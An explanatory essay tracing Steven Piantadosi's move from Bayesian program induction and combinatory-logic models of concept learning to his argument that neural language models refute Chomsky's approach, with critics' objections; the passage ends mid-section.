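# Steven Piantadosi's move from program induction in a language of thought to neural language models

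## The early work: learning concepts by writing programs

Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people learn numbers, concepts and language. He first became known for computer models in which a child learns a concept by putting together a small symbolic program. From 2023 he became known for arguing that large language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. Chomsky's tradition, generative linguistics, explains language by formal rules and innate principles. Piantadosi's two bodies of work seem to conflict, because the early models consist of explicit symbols and rules, while nobody writes such rules into a language model.

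Piantadosi's early work builds on the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking uses an inner system of symbols and rules for combining them, much as a language has words and a grammar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form in 1975. If thoughts have this form, learning a concept can be program induction, the search for a short program that explains the observed data. The search starts from primitives, the basic operations that a theorist assumes the learner already has. A neural network, by contrast, is a large mathematical function made of many simple units, and its behaviour depends on numerical parameters. Gradient learning adjusts all of those parameters a little in the direction that reduces the network's error fastest. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

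In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning and the language of thought* (2011), Piantadosi proposed that much of human learning is statistical inference over programs of this sort. He applied the idea to children learning number words and quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most"), and to adults learning artificial concepts in a large experiment. The work on number words illustrates the approach most clearly.

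### A program that counts

Children can recite the count list, up to "six" or beyond, before they know what the words mean. They learn the first three or four meanings one at a time, over about a year. A "two-knower", for example, can hand over one or two objects on request, but just gives a handful when asked for three or more. Then, at around three and a half, children suddenly grasp the rest. The psychologist Susan Carey explains this change by "bootstrapping", in which the child notices that each step along the count list means one more object in the set. Critics had called her account vague or even circular. In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) aimed to show that a version of it could run on a computer.

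Their learner hears number words while looking at sets of objects and tries to find a program that takes a set and returns the right word. The programs are expressions in lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of simpler ones, and the learner has fifteen primitives to build them from.

| Kind | Primitives | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Size tests | singleton?, doubleton?, tripleton? | Check whether a set has exactly one, two or three members |
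| Set operations | select, set-difference, union, intersection | Pick one member; take one set away from another; merge two sets; keep what two sets share |
| Logic | and, or, not, if | Combine truth values; choose between two results |
| Count list | next, prev, equal-word? | Step forwards or backwards through the words; compare two words |
| Recursion | L | Run the whole current program again on some set |

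These combine in infinitely many ways, and most of the combinations have nothing to do with counting. One program returns "one" for single objects and "two" for everything else, which is roughly the English distinction between singular and plural. Another starts again at "one" after every fourth or fifth object. The program that a successful learner ends up with is short:

```
λS. (if (singleton? S)
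        "one"
        (next (L (set-difference S (select S)))))
```

If the set S has one member, the program returns "one". Otherwise it removes a member, runs itself on the rest, and returns the number word that comes after the result.

Given three ducks, A, B and C, the program first checks whether the set is a singleton. It is not, so the program removes A and runs on {B, C}. That is not a singleton either, so it removes B and runs on {C}. {C} is a singleton, so this run returns "one". The run on {B, C} then returns the next word in the list, "two", and the outermost run returns the word after that, "three". Each removal adds one step along the list. The program contains no representation of three, and it would handle seven ducks in the same way, provided the list goes up to "seven".

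Why should a learner settle on this program out of infinitely many? Piantadosi and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is how probable a program is before the learner has heard anything. A grammar generates programs by a series of random choices, and since each further choice lowers the probability, long programs start out less probable than short ones. Programs that reuse the same parts get a higher prior than they otherwise would. Piantadosi and his coauthors also penalized recursion, because a learner needs extra memory to keep track of runs nested inside runs. They multiplied the prior of every recursive program by a number γ, and that of every other program by 1 − γ. In their main simulation the natural logarithm of γ was −25, which made recursive programs about 70 billion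 times less probable relative to the others than they would have been without the penalty.

The other term, the likelihood, measures how well a program predicts the words the learner hears. With N words in the count list and a reliability α, the probability of hearing a given word is:

- α + (1 − α)/N if the program returns that word;
- (1 − α)/N if the program returns a different word;
- 1/N if the program returns "undefined".

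With the paper's values, α = 0.75 and a list of ten words, these come to 0.775, 0.025 and 0.1. So a program scores four times higher for giving no answer than for giving a wrong one. Without this difference, the model's one-knower would call every set "one", which children don't do.

Piantadosi and colleagues took the frequencies of the number words from CHILDES, a database of recorded talk with children, using all English transcripts with children between 20 and 40 months old. But they simulated the scenes, pairing each set with the correct word with probability α and with a random word otherwise. Number word frequencies in such talk are very uneven. In *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023) give counts from the same database in which "one" makes up 68 per cent of the total and all the words above "three" together make up only 12 per cent.

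The stages follow from this arithmetic. A three-knower's program is correct up to three and undefined beyond. Each time the learner hears "five" with five objects in view, the counting program gives the event a probability of 0.775 and the three-knower's program gives it 0.1, so the odds shift towards the counting program by a factor of nearly eight. About a dozen such events offset the penalty on recursion. But words above "three" are rare, so the learner needs more than a hundred examples to hear a dozen of them. Until then, the three-knower's program remains more probable despite failing on larger numbers.

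As the data grew, the most probable program was first trivial (using the same word for every set, for example), then a one-knower's, a two-knower's and a three-knower's, and then, abruptly, the counting program. Children go through these stages in the same order. After 200 examples, the counting program was nearly 60,000 times as probable as the best three-knower program. The change is sudden because programs are discrete, with nothing halfway between a list of special cases and a recursive rule, so at some point the rule becomes more probable and replaces the list.

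The model matches children well in the order of the stages and the suddenness of the leap, but less well in timing. With no special penalty for recursion, it leaps too early, just after the one-knower stage. With a much heavier penalty, it lingers at the four-knower stage. Piantadosi and his coauthors acknowledged that γ, which sets the penalty, is a free parameter, so the model cannot predict exactly when the leap will come. But they found the childlike pattern over a very wide range, with the logarithm of γ anywhere from about −20 to −65, so it is unlikely to be merely a result of tuning. A later theory, *The compositional nature of number concepts*, credits the model with a "cogent account" of the leap but objects that it covers only one task.

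### The cost of search

Bayes' rule ranks programs but does not find them, so Piantadosi wrote LOTlib, a Python library, to search for them. It was under development by March 2012, when Brasoveanu (2012) passed on a demonstration of the number model in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The user defines a grammar of primitives, and LOTlib samples programs from it using a standard method called Metropolis-Hastings. The method starts from some program, picks a piece of it at random and regrows that piece from the grammar. If the new program has a higher posterior probability (the left-hand side of Bayes' rule), it usually replaces the old one. If it has a lower one, it still replaces the old one now and then, which keeps the search from getting stuck. After enough repetitions, the search spends time on each program in proportion to its posterior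 probability.

The search may have to try a great many programs. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and the computer has to run each candidate to see what it does. Worse, the search has no gradient to follow. Suppose it finds a counting program that is correct except that it applies L to S itself instead of to S with a member removed. The error is small, but the program now runs forever on any set of two or more, and this failure doesn't show how close the program is to being correct. Gradient learning avoids this problem because the gradient gives a direction in which to adjust each parameter of a network.

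Piantadosi and colleagues ran a million steps of search in the 2012 work, though they thought this far more than necessary. For the model to learn a number system that loops after five, they had to bias the search towards certain kinds of recursive definition. Their claim was about what an ideal learner would conclude from the evidence, and they did not present the random search as an account of how children think. But they did suggest that a hard search might be one reason children take so long to learn number words, in which case the model's slowness would count in its favour.

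Piantadosi kept using program search for years afterwards. He moved to combinatory logic, which has even fewer primitives, and in 2022 he applied a program learner to grammars.

### Finding the primitives by experiment

The choice of primitives determines which programs are short, and so which concepts are easy to learn. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used this link to infer the primitives from how people learn. The researchers taught 1,596 adults an invented word, "wudsy", which stood for one of 108 concepts, from "blue" to "exactly one other element is the same colour". Participants saw up to 25 sets of coloured shapes, guessed which objects were wudsy, and learned the right answers after each set. The researchers then gave the same sequences to learning models with different primitives and compared the models' errors with people's, on sequences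 they had kept out of the fitting. For concepts that need only words like "and", "or" and "not", the best set of primitives was a rich and redundant one that also contained "implies" and "if and only if". It explained 88 per cent of the variation in responses. A single primitive, "not both", can express all the same concepts and explained 84 per cent, but it did far worse on the measure the researchers relied on, the likelihood of the unseen responses. A model that judged objects by their similarity to earlier examples explained 55 per cent. Over the full set of concepts, the best model explained 66 per cent. It needed quantifiers over objects ("there is another object of the same shape") but did worse with quantifiers over properties ("there is a colour they all share"). The data did not show which of the top four sets of logical primitives was best. The researchers also chose the concepts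 by hand, many of them with rules in mind, so the similarity model's poor performance is weak evidence about everyday concepts such as "dog" or "chair".

The same article contains a challenge to the kind of model Piantadosi later turned to. He and his colleagues invited connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, to beat these results on the same data or explain how a network could learn this way. They expected this to be hard, because people learned relational rules from little data and would revise a guess after a single example. Yet they also denied that all or even most human thinking is logical in form, and they expected a full theory to combine their approach with non-symbolic ones.

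### How much was there from the start?

The oldest objection to the number model predates it. In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) criticized Carey's account, in which the child infers that the next word on the list means one more object. They argued that the child could consider this inference only if she could already represent "one more than n" for any n. The first few words also fit a system that starts over after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. A child who never adopts such a system, they argued, must already have something with the structure of the natural numbers, which leaves little to learn.

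Piantadosi and colleagues answered that none of their fifteen primitives takes the meaning of one number and returns the meaning of the next. L only runs whatever program is current. The learner can also form looping systems, but these score worse because their programs are longer and they predict the wrong words for large sets. To show that the model did not rule out looping systems in advance, the researchers relabelled the data so that six objects were "one" and seven were "two", and the model learned the looping system. Given singular and plural labels, it learned that distinction instead. The researchers acknowledged that it would count against their account if very young children found looping arithmetic as easy as handling small sets. Looping arithmetic would then have to be included among the primitives, and the predictions would change.

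This did not satisfy Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield. In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* (2013), they granted that the model learns to match words to set sizes and reorganises itself roughly as children do, but denied that it acquires a new kind of concept. The model recombines fifteen preselected primitives and tests the results against data, which fits Fodor's claim that learning never increases what a mind can express.

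This is right as a description, and the 2012 article had said much the same thing, that the underlying system can stay fixed throughout development while the learner builds new things in it. The two sides disagree about whether that counts as novelty. In one sense a programming language contains every program that anyone will ever write in it, but someone still has to write them, and finding a good one can be hard. Carey, however, had wanted a real break between the child's earlier and later concepts, and on that point the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

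Rips and colleagues also objected that the program's procedure differs from the way children count. Piantadosi and his colleagues had proposed in the 2012 article that children point at objects and say the words aloud to keep their place while the program runs, which is possible but was not part of the model. A further objection was that the program leaves open what happens after "ten", where the numbers might stop or go back to "one". Piantadosi's group had already conceded this gap. The model takes the count list as given, and they could only suggest that a learner who has met a new word at every step so far would most simply conclude that there is always another.

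Riley and colleagues reran the model with altered primitives, each time searching for 50,000 steps on 300 examples.

| Change to the primitives | Steps until it could count | Partial knowledge on the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 8,700 | One-, two- and three-knower |
| Without tripleton? | 6,200 | One- and two-knower |
| Without doubleton? | 35,100 | One-knower, then correct up to three with "one" for larger sets |
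| Without doubleton? and tripleton? | 24,300 | One-knower |
| With an added test for four | 33,100 | Two-, three- and four-knower |
| Without singleton? | never | Correct up to three, with "one" for larger sets |

They concluded that only a narrow choice of primitives gives both counting and the stages seen in children, and that researchers therefore need to explain why humans have those primitives and no others. That is a fair demand, but the runs are less decisive than the table suggests. The stages in it are successive best guesses during a search on a fixed body of data, whereas the 2012 stages came from giving the learner more and more data. Counting also remains possible in principle without singleton?, even though the runs without it failed. A program can still recognise a set of two or more by picking one member, picking another from the remainder, and checking with doubleton? whether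 they make a pair (provided that picking from an empty set yields nothing). That makes the counting program longer, and 50,000 steps may not have been enough to find it.

Riley and colleagues observed in a footnote that the model may lack a successor function but seems to presuppose a predecessor. Together, *select* and *set-difference* turn a set into one with one fewer member, and *next* goes from a word to the word after it. The learner therefore starts with a way to step through sets and a way to step through words, and discovers that these steps can be matched. This is a real discovery, and the one Carey described, but it is much less than deriving number from nothing.

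There is some independent evidence that young children can find procedures in data. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, children who did not yet count fully still scored above chance on nearly every measure. In *The algorithmic origins of counting*, Piantadosi (2023) presented a new version of the model that again acquires a counting procedure from sets and words. He offered it as a response to several of the critiques and as a possible route to further parts of mathematics. When the paper came out in November 2023, he was already arguing in public for large language models as theories of language.

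## Building symbols from combinatory logic

The number-word model starts with primitives whose meanings are already defined. In a July 2018 talk, *What lies beneath the Language of Thought*, Piantadosi asked where such primitives come from, and whether researchers like him were "committed to newborns having the full power of a compiler", the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. He also wondered how anyone could find if-statements and sets in something as messy as a brain.

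In *The Computational Origin of Representation*, which appeared online in November 2020, Piantadosi (2020) argued that a language of thought needs only a few rules for rearranging symbols. Its primitives need no meanings of their own, because meaning comes from the way the resulting structures act on one another. He had a developmental reason for proposing this, since children under three seem unable to reason "it's in A or B, it isn't in A, so it's in B", which suggests that they may have to learn even basic logic.

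For the rules he turned to combinatory logic, a minimal system from the early twentieth century in which two rewrite rules can express any computable function:

```
(K x y)   → x
(S x y z) → ((x z) (y z))
```

Here x, y and z stand for any expressions, including ones made of S and K. K returns its first argument and discards the second. S applies each of its first two arguments to the third, then applies the first result to the second. An expression with too few arguments stays as it is until the missing ones are supplied, so ((K x) y) works just like (K x y).

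A standard way to get logic out of these rules is to treat a truth value as a choice between two things. Let "true" be K and "false" be (S K):

```
(K x y)   → x
(S K x y) → ((K y) (x y)) → y
```

"True" returns the first of two arguments and "false" returns the second. "p and q" can then be written as (p q false), which returns q if p is true and "false" if p is false. "And" can also be written without variables, as ((S S) (K (K (S K)))), which turns into (p q false) when p and q follow it.

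These three structures behave exactly as "true", "false" and "and" should, although neither rule is about truth. This is Church encoding, which makes one system behave like another so that the parts of the first stand for the parts of the second.

### From facts to predictions

A learner would have to find such encodings from experience. Piantadosi wrote a program called Churiso to show that this is possible. It takes a list of relational facts, such as "the successor of winter is spring", in which the words are arbitrary labels. It then searches for an S-and-K structure for each label so that every fact holds when the two rules are applied.

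Usually many assignments will do, so the program needs a preference. Piantadosi proposed a prior that favours encodings that are short and run quickly:

P(encoding) ∝ (1/2)^(t + l)

Here l is the number of S's and K's in the encoding, and t is the number of steps needed to work out the facts. Counting steps also lets the search handle programs that never stop. An expression still running after 1,000 steps has a prior of at most (1/2)^1000, so the search can drop it without knowing whether it would ever finish. In the demonstrations he simplified this by considering only encodings that satisfy all the facts and preferring the fastest.

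In the number example, the program receives three facts:

```
(succ one)   → two
(succ two)   → three
(succ three) → four
```

One simple encoding makes "succ" S and "one" K. Then "two" has to be (S K), "three" (S (S K)) and "four" (S (S (S K))). S needs three arguments and never has more than one here, so nothing reduces and the running time is zero. The facts don't include the successor of four, but the encoding gives (S (S (S (S K)))), which differs from all the earlier numbers, and every later successor is new too. Churiso's own solution works on this principle, with a successor that always lacks arguments and so builds a larger structure each time.

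The three facts also fit a system in which the successor of four is one. But a loop requires an encoding that reduces back to where it started. For the four seasons, which form a loop, Churiso needed ((S ((S S) S)) K) for the successor relation alone. The preference for simple, fast encodings therefore favours endless numbers unless the facts require a loop. Piantadosi suggested that this might answer Rips and colleagues, who had asked where the structure of the natural numbers comes from.

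It is a partial answer, because the learner doesn't count anything (the model has no sets) and the facts already present "succ" as a single relation that holds at every step. A critic could add that the endless supply of new numbers comes from the notation, in which expressions can always grow. Still, the example shows that a learner can prefer an unending sequence to a loop without having either as a primitive.

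Churiso makes more surprising predictions in other domains, such as magnetism. Piantadosi gave it facts about which of four objects attract each other, but no labels marking two as positive and two as negative. When allowed to give several objects the same structure, it gave one structure to both positives and another to both negatives. Piantadosi then added a fifth object and a single fact, that one of the negatives attracts it. The program gave the new object the same structure as the positives, and so predicted that it would also attract the other negative and repel both positives.

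For dominance, the facts covered nearly every pair among four animals but did not compare the top animal with the bottom one. The encoding correctly ranked the top animal higher. Fish can make this kind of inference from less information. Piantadosi attributed the difference to Churiso having no built-in assumption of a hierarchy, which the fish may have.

The program also found encodings for if-then-else, for lists and trees, and for recursion, which was a primitive in the number-word model. It learned to recognise strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", with equal numbers of each letter, including strings much longer than those in its facts, though nothing guaranteed that it would reject incorrect strings. It was poor at rote memory and needed very complex structures to store five short English words. Piantadosi judged these generalizations by whether they fit simple intuitions, and the article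 reports no experiment comparing them with people's.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi took this to support conceptual role theories, which hold that a symbol's meaning lies in its relations to other symbols and its part in a computation. The philosopher Ned Block had illustrated the view with his first physics course, where he learned to use new terms such as "force" and "mass" together, without definitions in words he already knew. Piantadosi thought the weakness of such theories was that nobody had said precisely what a role was. In combinatory logic, a role is the way a structure behaves when applied to other structures.

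Piantadosi's own encoding of logic differs from the standard one above, and the difference shows how much an expression's meaning depends on the surrounding system. He made "true" (K K) and "false" K, whereas K is "true" in the standard version. His "or" is ((S S) (K (K K))), which, given p and q, reduces to (p q K). This means "p or q" with his truth values but "if p then q" with the standard ones, because it then gives q when p is true and "true" when p is false.

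So an expression has no meaning in isolation, as the theory requires. This raises an old worry about holism, that two people can hardly ever share a concept if its meaning depends on everything else a person believes. Piantadosi replied that roles can be local: the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" may depend only on each other.

A harder problem is that encodings are easy to find. In an appendix, Piantadosi sketched a proof that combinatory logic can represent any consistent set of facts, provided the modeller may choose what it means to apply one symbol to another. The proof numbers the symbols and fits a polynomial through the resulting table, which he warned would generalize wildly. The existence of an encoding is therefore no evidence that a mind uses it, and selecting the right one depends almost entirely on the preference for simple, fast encodings. That preference depends on the choice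 of S and K, since infinitely many other sets of rules have the same power and may favour different generalizations.

The same difficulty affects claims about physical systems. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that without restrictions on the mapping, one could read virtually any logic into any neural network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that even a rock has enough states to count as running almost any bounded computation. Piantadosi answered that a good theory would attribute computations to a rock only if doing so explained something. For brains, he predicted that researchers would find a few basic states whose interactions build the larger structures. This prediction is falsifiable, but the article offers no neural evidence for it.

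The seasons example suggests that roles alone cannot connect a symbol to the world. In one of Churiso's solutions, K stands for fall. If every season is moved one place round the cycle, so that K stands for summer, all four facts still hold. The positives and negatives in the magnetism example can be swapped in the same way. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* argues more generally that an encoded computation does not determine which mathematics it carries out or what situation that mathematics represents.

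Piantadosi discussed a more exotic case, Putnam's "twin earth", where a substance behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. The two substances play the same role in people's thinking, but the words for them seem to differ in meaning. In a footnote, he suggested that we learn something from this about the word "meaning" but little about how minds work. He may be right about twin earth, but that doesn't solve the problem with the seasons, because a farmer whose symbols were off by one season would plant at the wrong time. Roles seem able to give a set of symbols its structure but not to determine what the structure is about, so something else has to link the symbols to snow and heat. Piantadosi acknowledged that his theory left out perception and action, and pointed to "two-factor" versions of conceptual role, which add such links.

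The theory also gave Piantadosi a new reply to Fodor, who held that learning can only recombine concepts a person already has. Piantadosi accepted that learners build new concepts by composition, but denied that the starting pieces need to be concepts, since S and K are innate dynamics with no innate meaning. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) argued that people probably cannot gain expressive power in theory, but that learning changes what a mind with limited time and memory can express in practice. They also noted that a neural network's possible settings exist before training, just as a program learner's possible programs exist before learning. Moving from programs to networks would therefore not answer Fodor by itself.

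### A neural version, except for the learning

Piantadosi wanted a level of description between symbols and neurons that could connect theories of the two. S and K suit this purpose because every expression built from them is a binary tree, in which each fork has two branches. To run the rules, a network needs to be able to store these trees, join two trees into one, take the first part of a tree, and take the rest. To apply K, it takes the tree apart and keeps the first argument. To apply S, it takes out the three arguments, x, y and z, and joins them as ((x z) (y z)).

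The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had shown in 1990 how a network could do all three. His scheme multiplies the numbers representing each symbol by the numbers representing its position in the tree, then adds the results. Piantadosi outlined a design in which the network runs S and K, structures of S and K behave as logic or number, and ordinary symbolic thought is built on those structures. He included himself among the symbolic modellers who had left implementation to neural modellers. He now thought the main obstacle had been that symbolic researchers had not worked out how symbols get their meaning.

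But the network in this design only runs encodings that something else has found. In the demonstrations, a conventional program found them by trying structures in order of length and backtracking whenever a fact did not hold. With c candidate structures and n labels, the number of combinations can reach cⁿ. The facts reduce this a good deal. In the number example, choosing "succ" and "one" settles the other three labels. Churiso learned three small domains at once, with eighteen labels in all, but Piantadosi expected the amount of computation to grow exponentially. He did not offer the procedure as an account of how people search. He also wrote the facts himself, already divided into objects and relations, which is a large part of what a child would have to work out.

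Later researchers have run into these limits. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) objects that the system computes its representations afresh for each domain and cannot reuse them. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* adopts combinatory logic, citing Piantadosi's argument for it, but starts with ready-made operations for reading an object's spots and stripes and for adding and multiplying. These are the kind of primitive he had set out to remove, though the paper describes their use as a matter of explanatory convenience.

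In an online thread in November 2020, Piantadosi said that a neural version of the representation is easy in principle but that neural learning is missing. The article also calls a neural implementation of search and inference an important next step. This was more than two years before his public case for language models, and it is the best evidence of continuity between the two periods. He already wanted networks to do the learning and already held the view of meaning that *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) would apply to those systems.

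In 2020, however, Piantadosi wanted a network that could learn structures like those of combinatory logic, and the article contains a reason to think this would be hard. A small change in what a person sees usually makes a small change in the perceptual representation, whereas one new fact can change everything in a logical system. Gradient learning works by many small adjustments and depends on the kind of smoothness found in perception. Piantadosi knew of no good general way to give logic-like representations that smoothness, and suspected there might be none for any system able to express every computation.

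## Why he came to favour language models as theories of language

Fourteen months before he first argued that language models refute Chomsky, Piantadosi made a similar case against innate grammar using symbolic programs. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) took the kind of learner he had used for number words and applied it to grammars.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that, under certain assumptions, no learner can master even some quite simple families of languages from correct sentences alone. If a child guesses a language that is too large, and nobody tells her which sentences are wrong, nothing she hears will contradict her. Many linguists concluded from Gold's theorem that most of grammar must be innate. In an interview with Guan, Niyogi and colleagues for *Tackling Language Learning* (2022), Piantadosi objected that by this standard people could hardly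 learn anything, yet they learn to tie their shoelaces and take derivatives.

The learner looks for a program that produces the strings it has seen. It builds programs from primitives that include recursion, if-statements, set operations and a few string operations, such as taking the first character, taking the rest, joining two strings and inserting one into another. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (2025) counts 82 tested grammars and sorts them by how much memory they need. Regular languages, such as repetitions of "ab", need only a fixed amount. Context-free languages include strings like "aaabbb", where the number of a's must match the number of b's, much as clauses nest inside clauses. Context-sensitive languages include strings like "aaabbbccc", a pattern that no context-free grammar can capture in general. A short recursive program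 can produce the "aaabbb" pattern by either returning nothing or joining an "a", the result of running itself again, and a "b".

The learner learned almost all of the 82 languages, including fragments of natural language such as the English system of "may", "might" and "can", from small numbers of correct examples. It generalized far sooner than a comparison system that only memorized strings. It did badly on some languages in which several letters must occur equally often but in any order, because its primitives can express those only in long programs. Piantadosi told Guan and colleagues that the search was "similar to a random search" and that people probably have something better. His main point was that the learning problem can be solved at all.

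Two letters to the journal disputed this. The linguist Jordan Kodner and two coauthors wrote that the model converts its hypotheses into probabilistic context-free grammars before testing them. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, correctly answered that it compares programs without making that conversion, which could not have worked because some of the languages it learned are not context-free. Murphy and Leivada objected that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, replied that a model without structure could not generalize as theirs does. They are right that the programs have structure, but a program can produce the right strings with the wrong structure. For example, the words in "old men and women" can be grouped in two ways, and a test that checks only strings cannot show which grouping a learner has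 found.

### From rules to parameters

Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), a chapter he first posted online in March 2023, that a trained language model is itself a theory of language. By "generative" linguistics he meant Chomsky's mainstream versions, the latest of which is minimalism. Ramchand (2025) insists that criticism of minimalism is not criticism of generative linguistics as a whole.

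How can a mass of numbers be a theory? Piantadosi imagined a physicist who does not know whether a force weakens with distance r or with its square. The physicist can write both possibilities into one equation:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

The first law is right if the measurements fit best with α near 1, and the second is right if they fit best with α near 0. Adjusting a parameter is therefore a way of choosing between theories. A neural network has billions of parameters, whose settings cover an enormous range of possible theories that nobody wrote down beforehand.

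Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, objected that the physicist in this story already has two theories, and the fitting only decides between them. They instead compared language models to neural networks that predict how three bodies move under each other's gravity, a problem with no general formula, and argued that nobody would replace the theory of gravity with such a network. The objection exposes a real gap in the analogy, because a linguist with a trained network still has to find out what has been learned, whereas a physicist who finds α near 0 already knows.

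The biggest change from Piantadosi's earlier work is in the method of search. Gradient learning works on a neural network because the network's parameters are continuous. Piantadosi argued that gradient learning may be the best method even for a learner who needs to end up with a discrete grammar. Engineers often solve a problem with strict constraints by first solving a softer version of it, and a continuous system can still reach a discrete answer, as when a parameter settles on 0. For example, a model trained on English reliably puts subjects before verbs, although nothing in its design requires this.

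His own program-learning models had no gradient to learn from, and in 2020 he doubted that logic-like representations could ever be smooth enough for gradient learning. By 2023 he was citing language models that had learned to produce hierarchical sentences by gradient learning alone. He does not connect the two points, but the success of these models seems to have removed, at least for grammar, an obstacle he had considered serious.

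Piantadosi also called the models' representations maximal, whereas Chomsky's are meant to be minimal. Minimalism builds sentences with "merge", an operation that joins two elements into one. Piantadosi asked why merge should count as simpler than, say, combinatory logic, and noted that language models have no such core operation. They store huge numbers of phrases and constructions and let distant words influence one another. Chomsky had argued that a child cannot set a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. Piantadosi replied that parameters don't have to be set one at a time, because a single sentence with the subject before the verb can shift millions of them. Spare parameters may also make the search easier, just as a jigsaw is easier if you can lift the pieces off the table instead of only sliding them around.

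### What became of simplicity

Piantadosi kept much of the older theory of learning in the chapter. He compared language models to automated scientists that search an almost unrestricted space for the theory that best accounts for the data. He still measured success by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in the most efficient code. An event with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a word with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. Making the data more probable is therefore the same as shortening its description.

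In the program models, however, description length had two parts. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives:

−log P(program | data) = −log P(data | program) − log P(program) + a constant

The first term on the right is the length of the data once the program is known, and the second is the length of the program. The number-word learner had to keep both small, but a network trained purely to predict text keeps only the first small. Piantadosi noted that engineers often add penalties on complexity, but these restrict complexity much less than a direct preference for short programs does. So he kept the measure, but program length now matters much less in it.

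The linguist Roni Katzir made a related point in his reply to the chapter. He and his colleagues had found that several current networks did poorly on patterns with matching numbers of letters. When they trained networks to minimize total description length, instead of by the usual gradient method, the networks found perfect solutions. This poses a problem for the argument from gradient search, because Yang and Piantadosi's symbolic learner had done well on patterns of the same general kind. Piantadosi answered his critics in a postscript in the summer of 2023 but did not address this point.

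### Borrowing support from the program learner

In the postscript, Piantadosi used the symbolic learner to defend the networks. He had written that language models succeed in an unconstrained space of possible grammars. Kodner, Payne and Heinz answered that deep networks have strong biases that nobody fully understands. They added that every known method for learning all computable languages needs infeasible amounts of time and data. A well-known proof by Chater and Vitányi that such learning is possible relies on calculations that no computer can carry out.

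Piantadosi conceded that "relatively unconstrained" would have been a better term. But he called the claim about time and data strange, because a model he built with Yang had learned key parts of grammar from tiny amounts of data while searching a huge space of programs. He argued that a large space need not require much data, since each bit of information can halve the number of likely hypotheses, and thirty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a billion.

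The result about programs refutes the idea that a large hypothesis space always demands a lot of data, whether the learner is a program learner or a network. It is weak evidence about how long learning takes, since halving the number of candidates thirty times takes few facts but may take a great deal of computation, and the program learner's search was close to random. That learner also strongly favoured short programs, and it failed where the right program was long. Kodner and colleagues were writing about learners that must succeed on every computable language, so their claim and the result on 82 grammars can both be true.

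The program learner needs little data because it prefers short programs. Its success shows that some general-purpose learner can acquire grammatical patterns from a few examples, which supports the case against innate grammar that Piantadosi has made with both kinds of model. But a transformer, the type of network behind language models, has no built-in preference for short programs, so only experiments on neural networks can show whether they can do the same.

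### How much data a network needs

By Kodner and colleagues' figures, a child hears at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion. At that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as many words.

Piantadosi replied that most of this text probably teaches models about meaning and the world, which children can learn about in other ways. He cited work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words already captured most features of syntax. In the chapter he predicted that learning from small datasets would be possible "with small architectural tweaks", and looked to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child receives.

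This prediction is hard to test because a sentence can be probable without being grammatical. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example from GPT-2, an earlier model. GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are".

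Kodner and colleagues examined BLiMP, a widely used collection of such pairs that is part of the BabyLM tests. In two-thirds of its items on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the subject is still the first noun. A model could get all of these items right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun, without grasping hierarchy. They also noted that BabyLM's limit of 100 million words corresponds to the input of a ten-year-old, whereas children show many of the relevant abilities by three or four. High scores on these tests would therefore support Piantadosi's prediction less than they appear to.

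More recent work gives the prediction some support. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is". A learner who goes by word order alone would move the first. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions in 2018, the networks adopted the word-order rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a different, more realistic training objective, and their models learned the correct, hierarchical rule. What a network learns from a fixed amount of data can therefore depend on how it is trained, as Piantadosi expected. But this is only one construction in a child's grammar, and Futrell and Mahowald still list data size among the things researchers should study.

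Kodner and colleagues argued that if engineers do find the right adjustments, those built-in biases will amount to a form of Chomsky's universal grammar. Piantadosi thought this "deeply mistaken". Any learner has biases, and the dispute is about whether the necessary ones are innate, specific to language and of the kind Chomsky described. He seems to have the stronger argument, because if any useful bias counted as universal grammar, no learning model could be evidence against it.

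### Prediction and explanation

A model that needed no more data than a child might still explain nothing. Kodner and colleagues compared language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre and predicted the planets' positions very well by adding circles upon circles. Copernicus's predictions were less accurate at first, but his model was closer to the truth. Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms, as it does when aeroplanes and birds fly.

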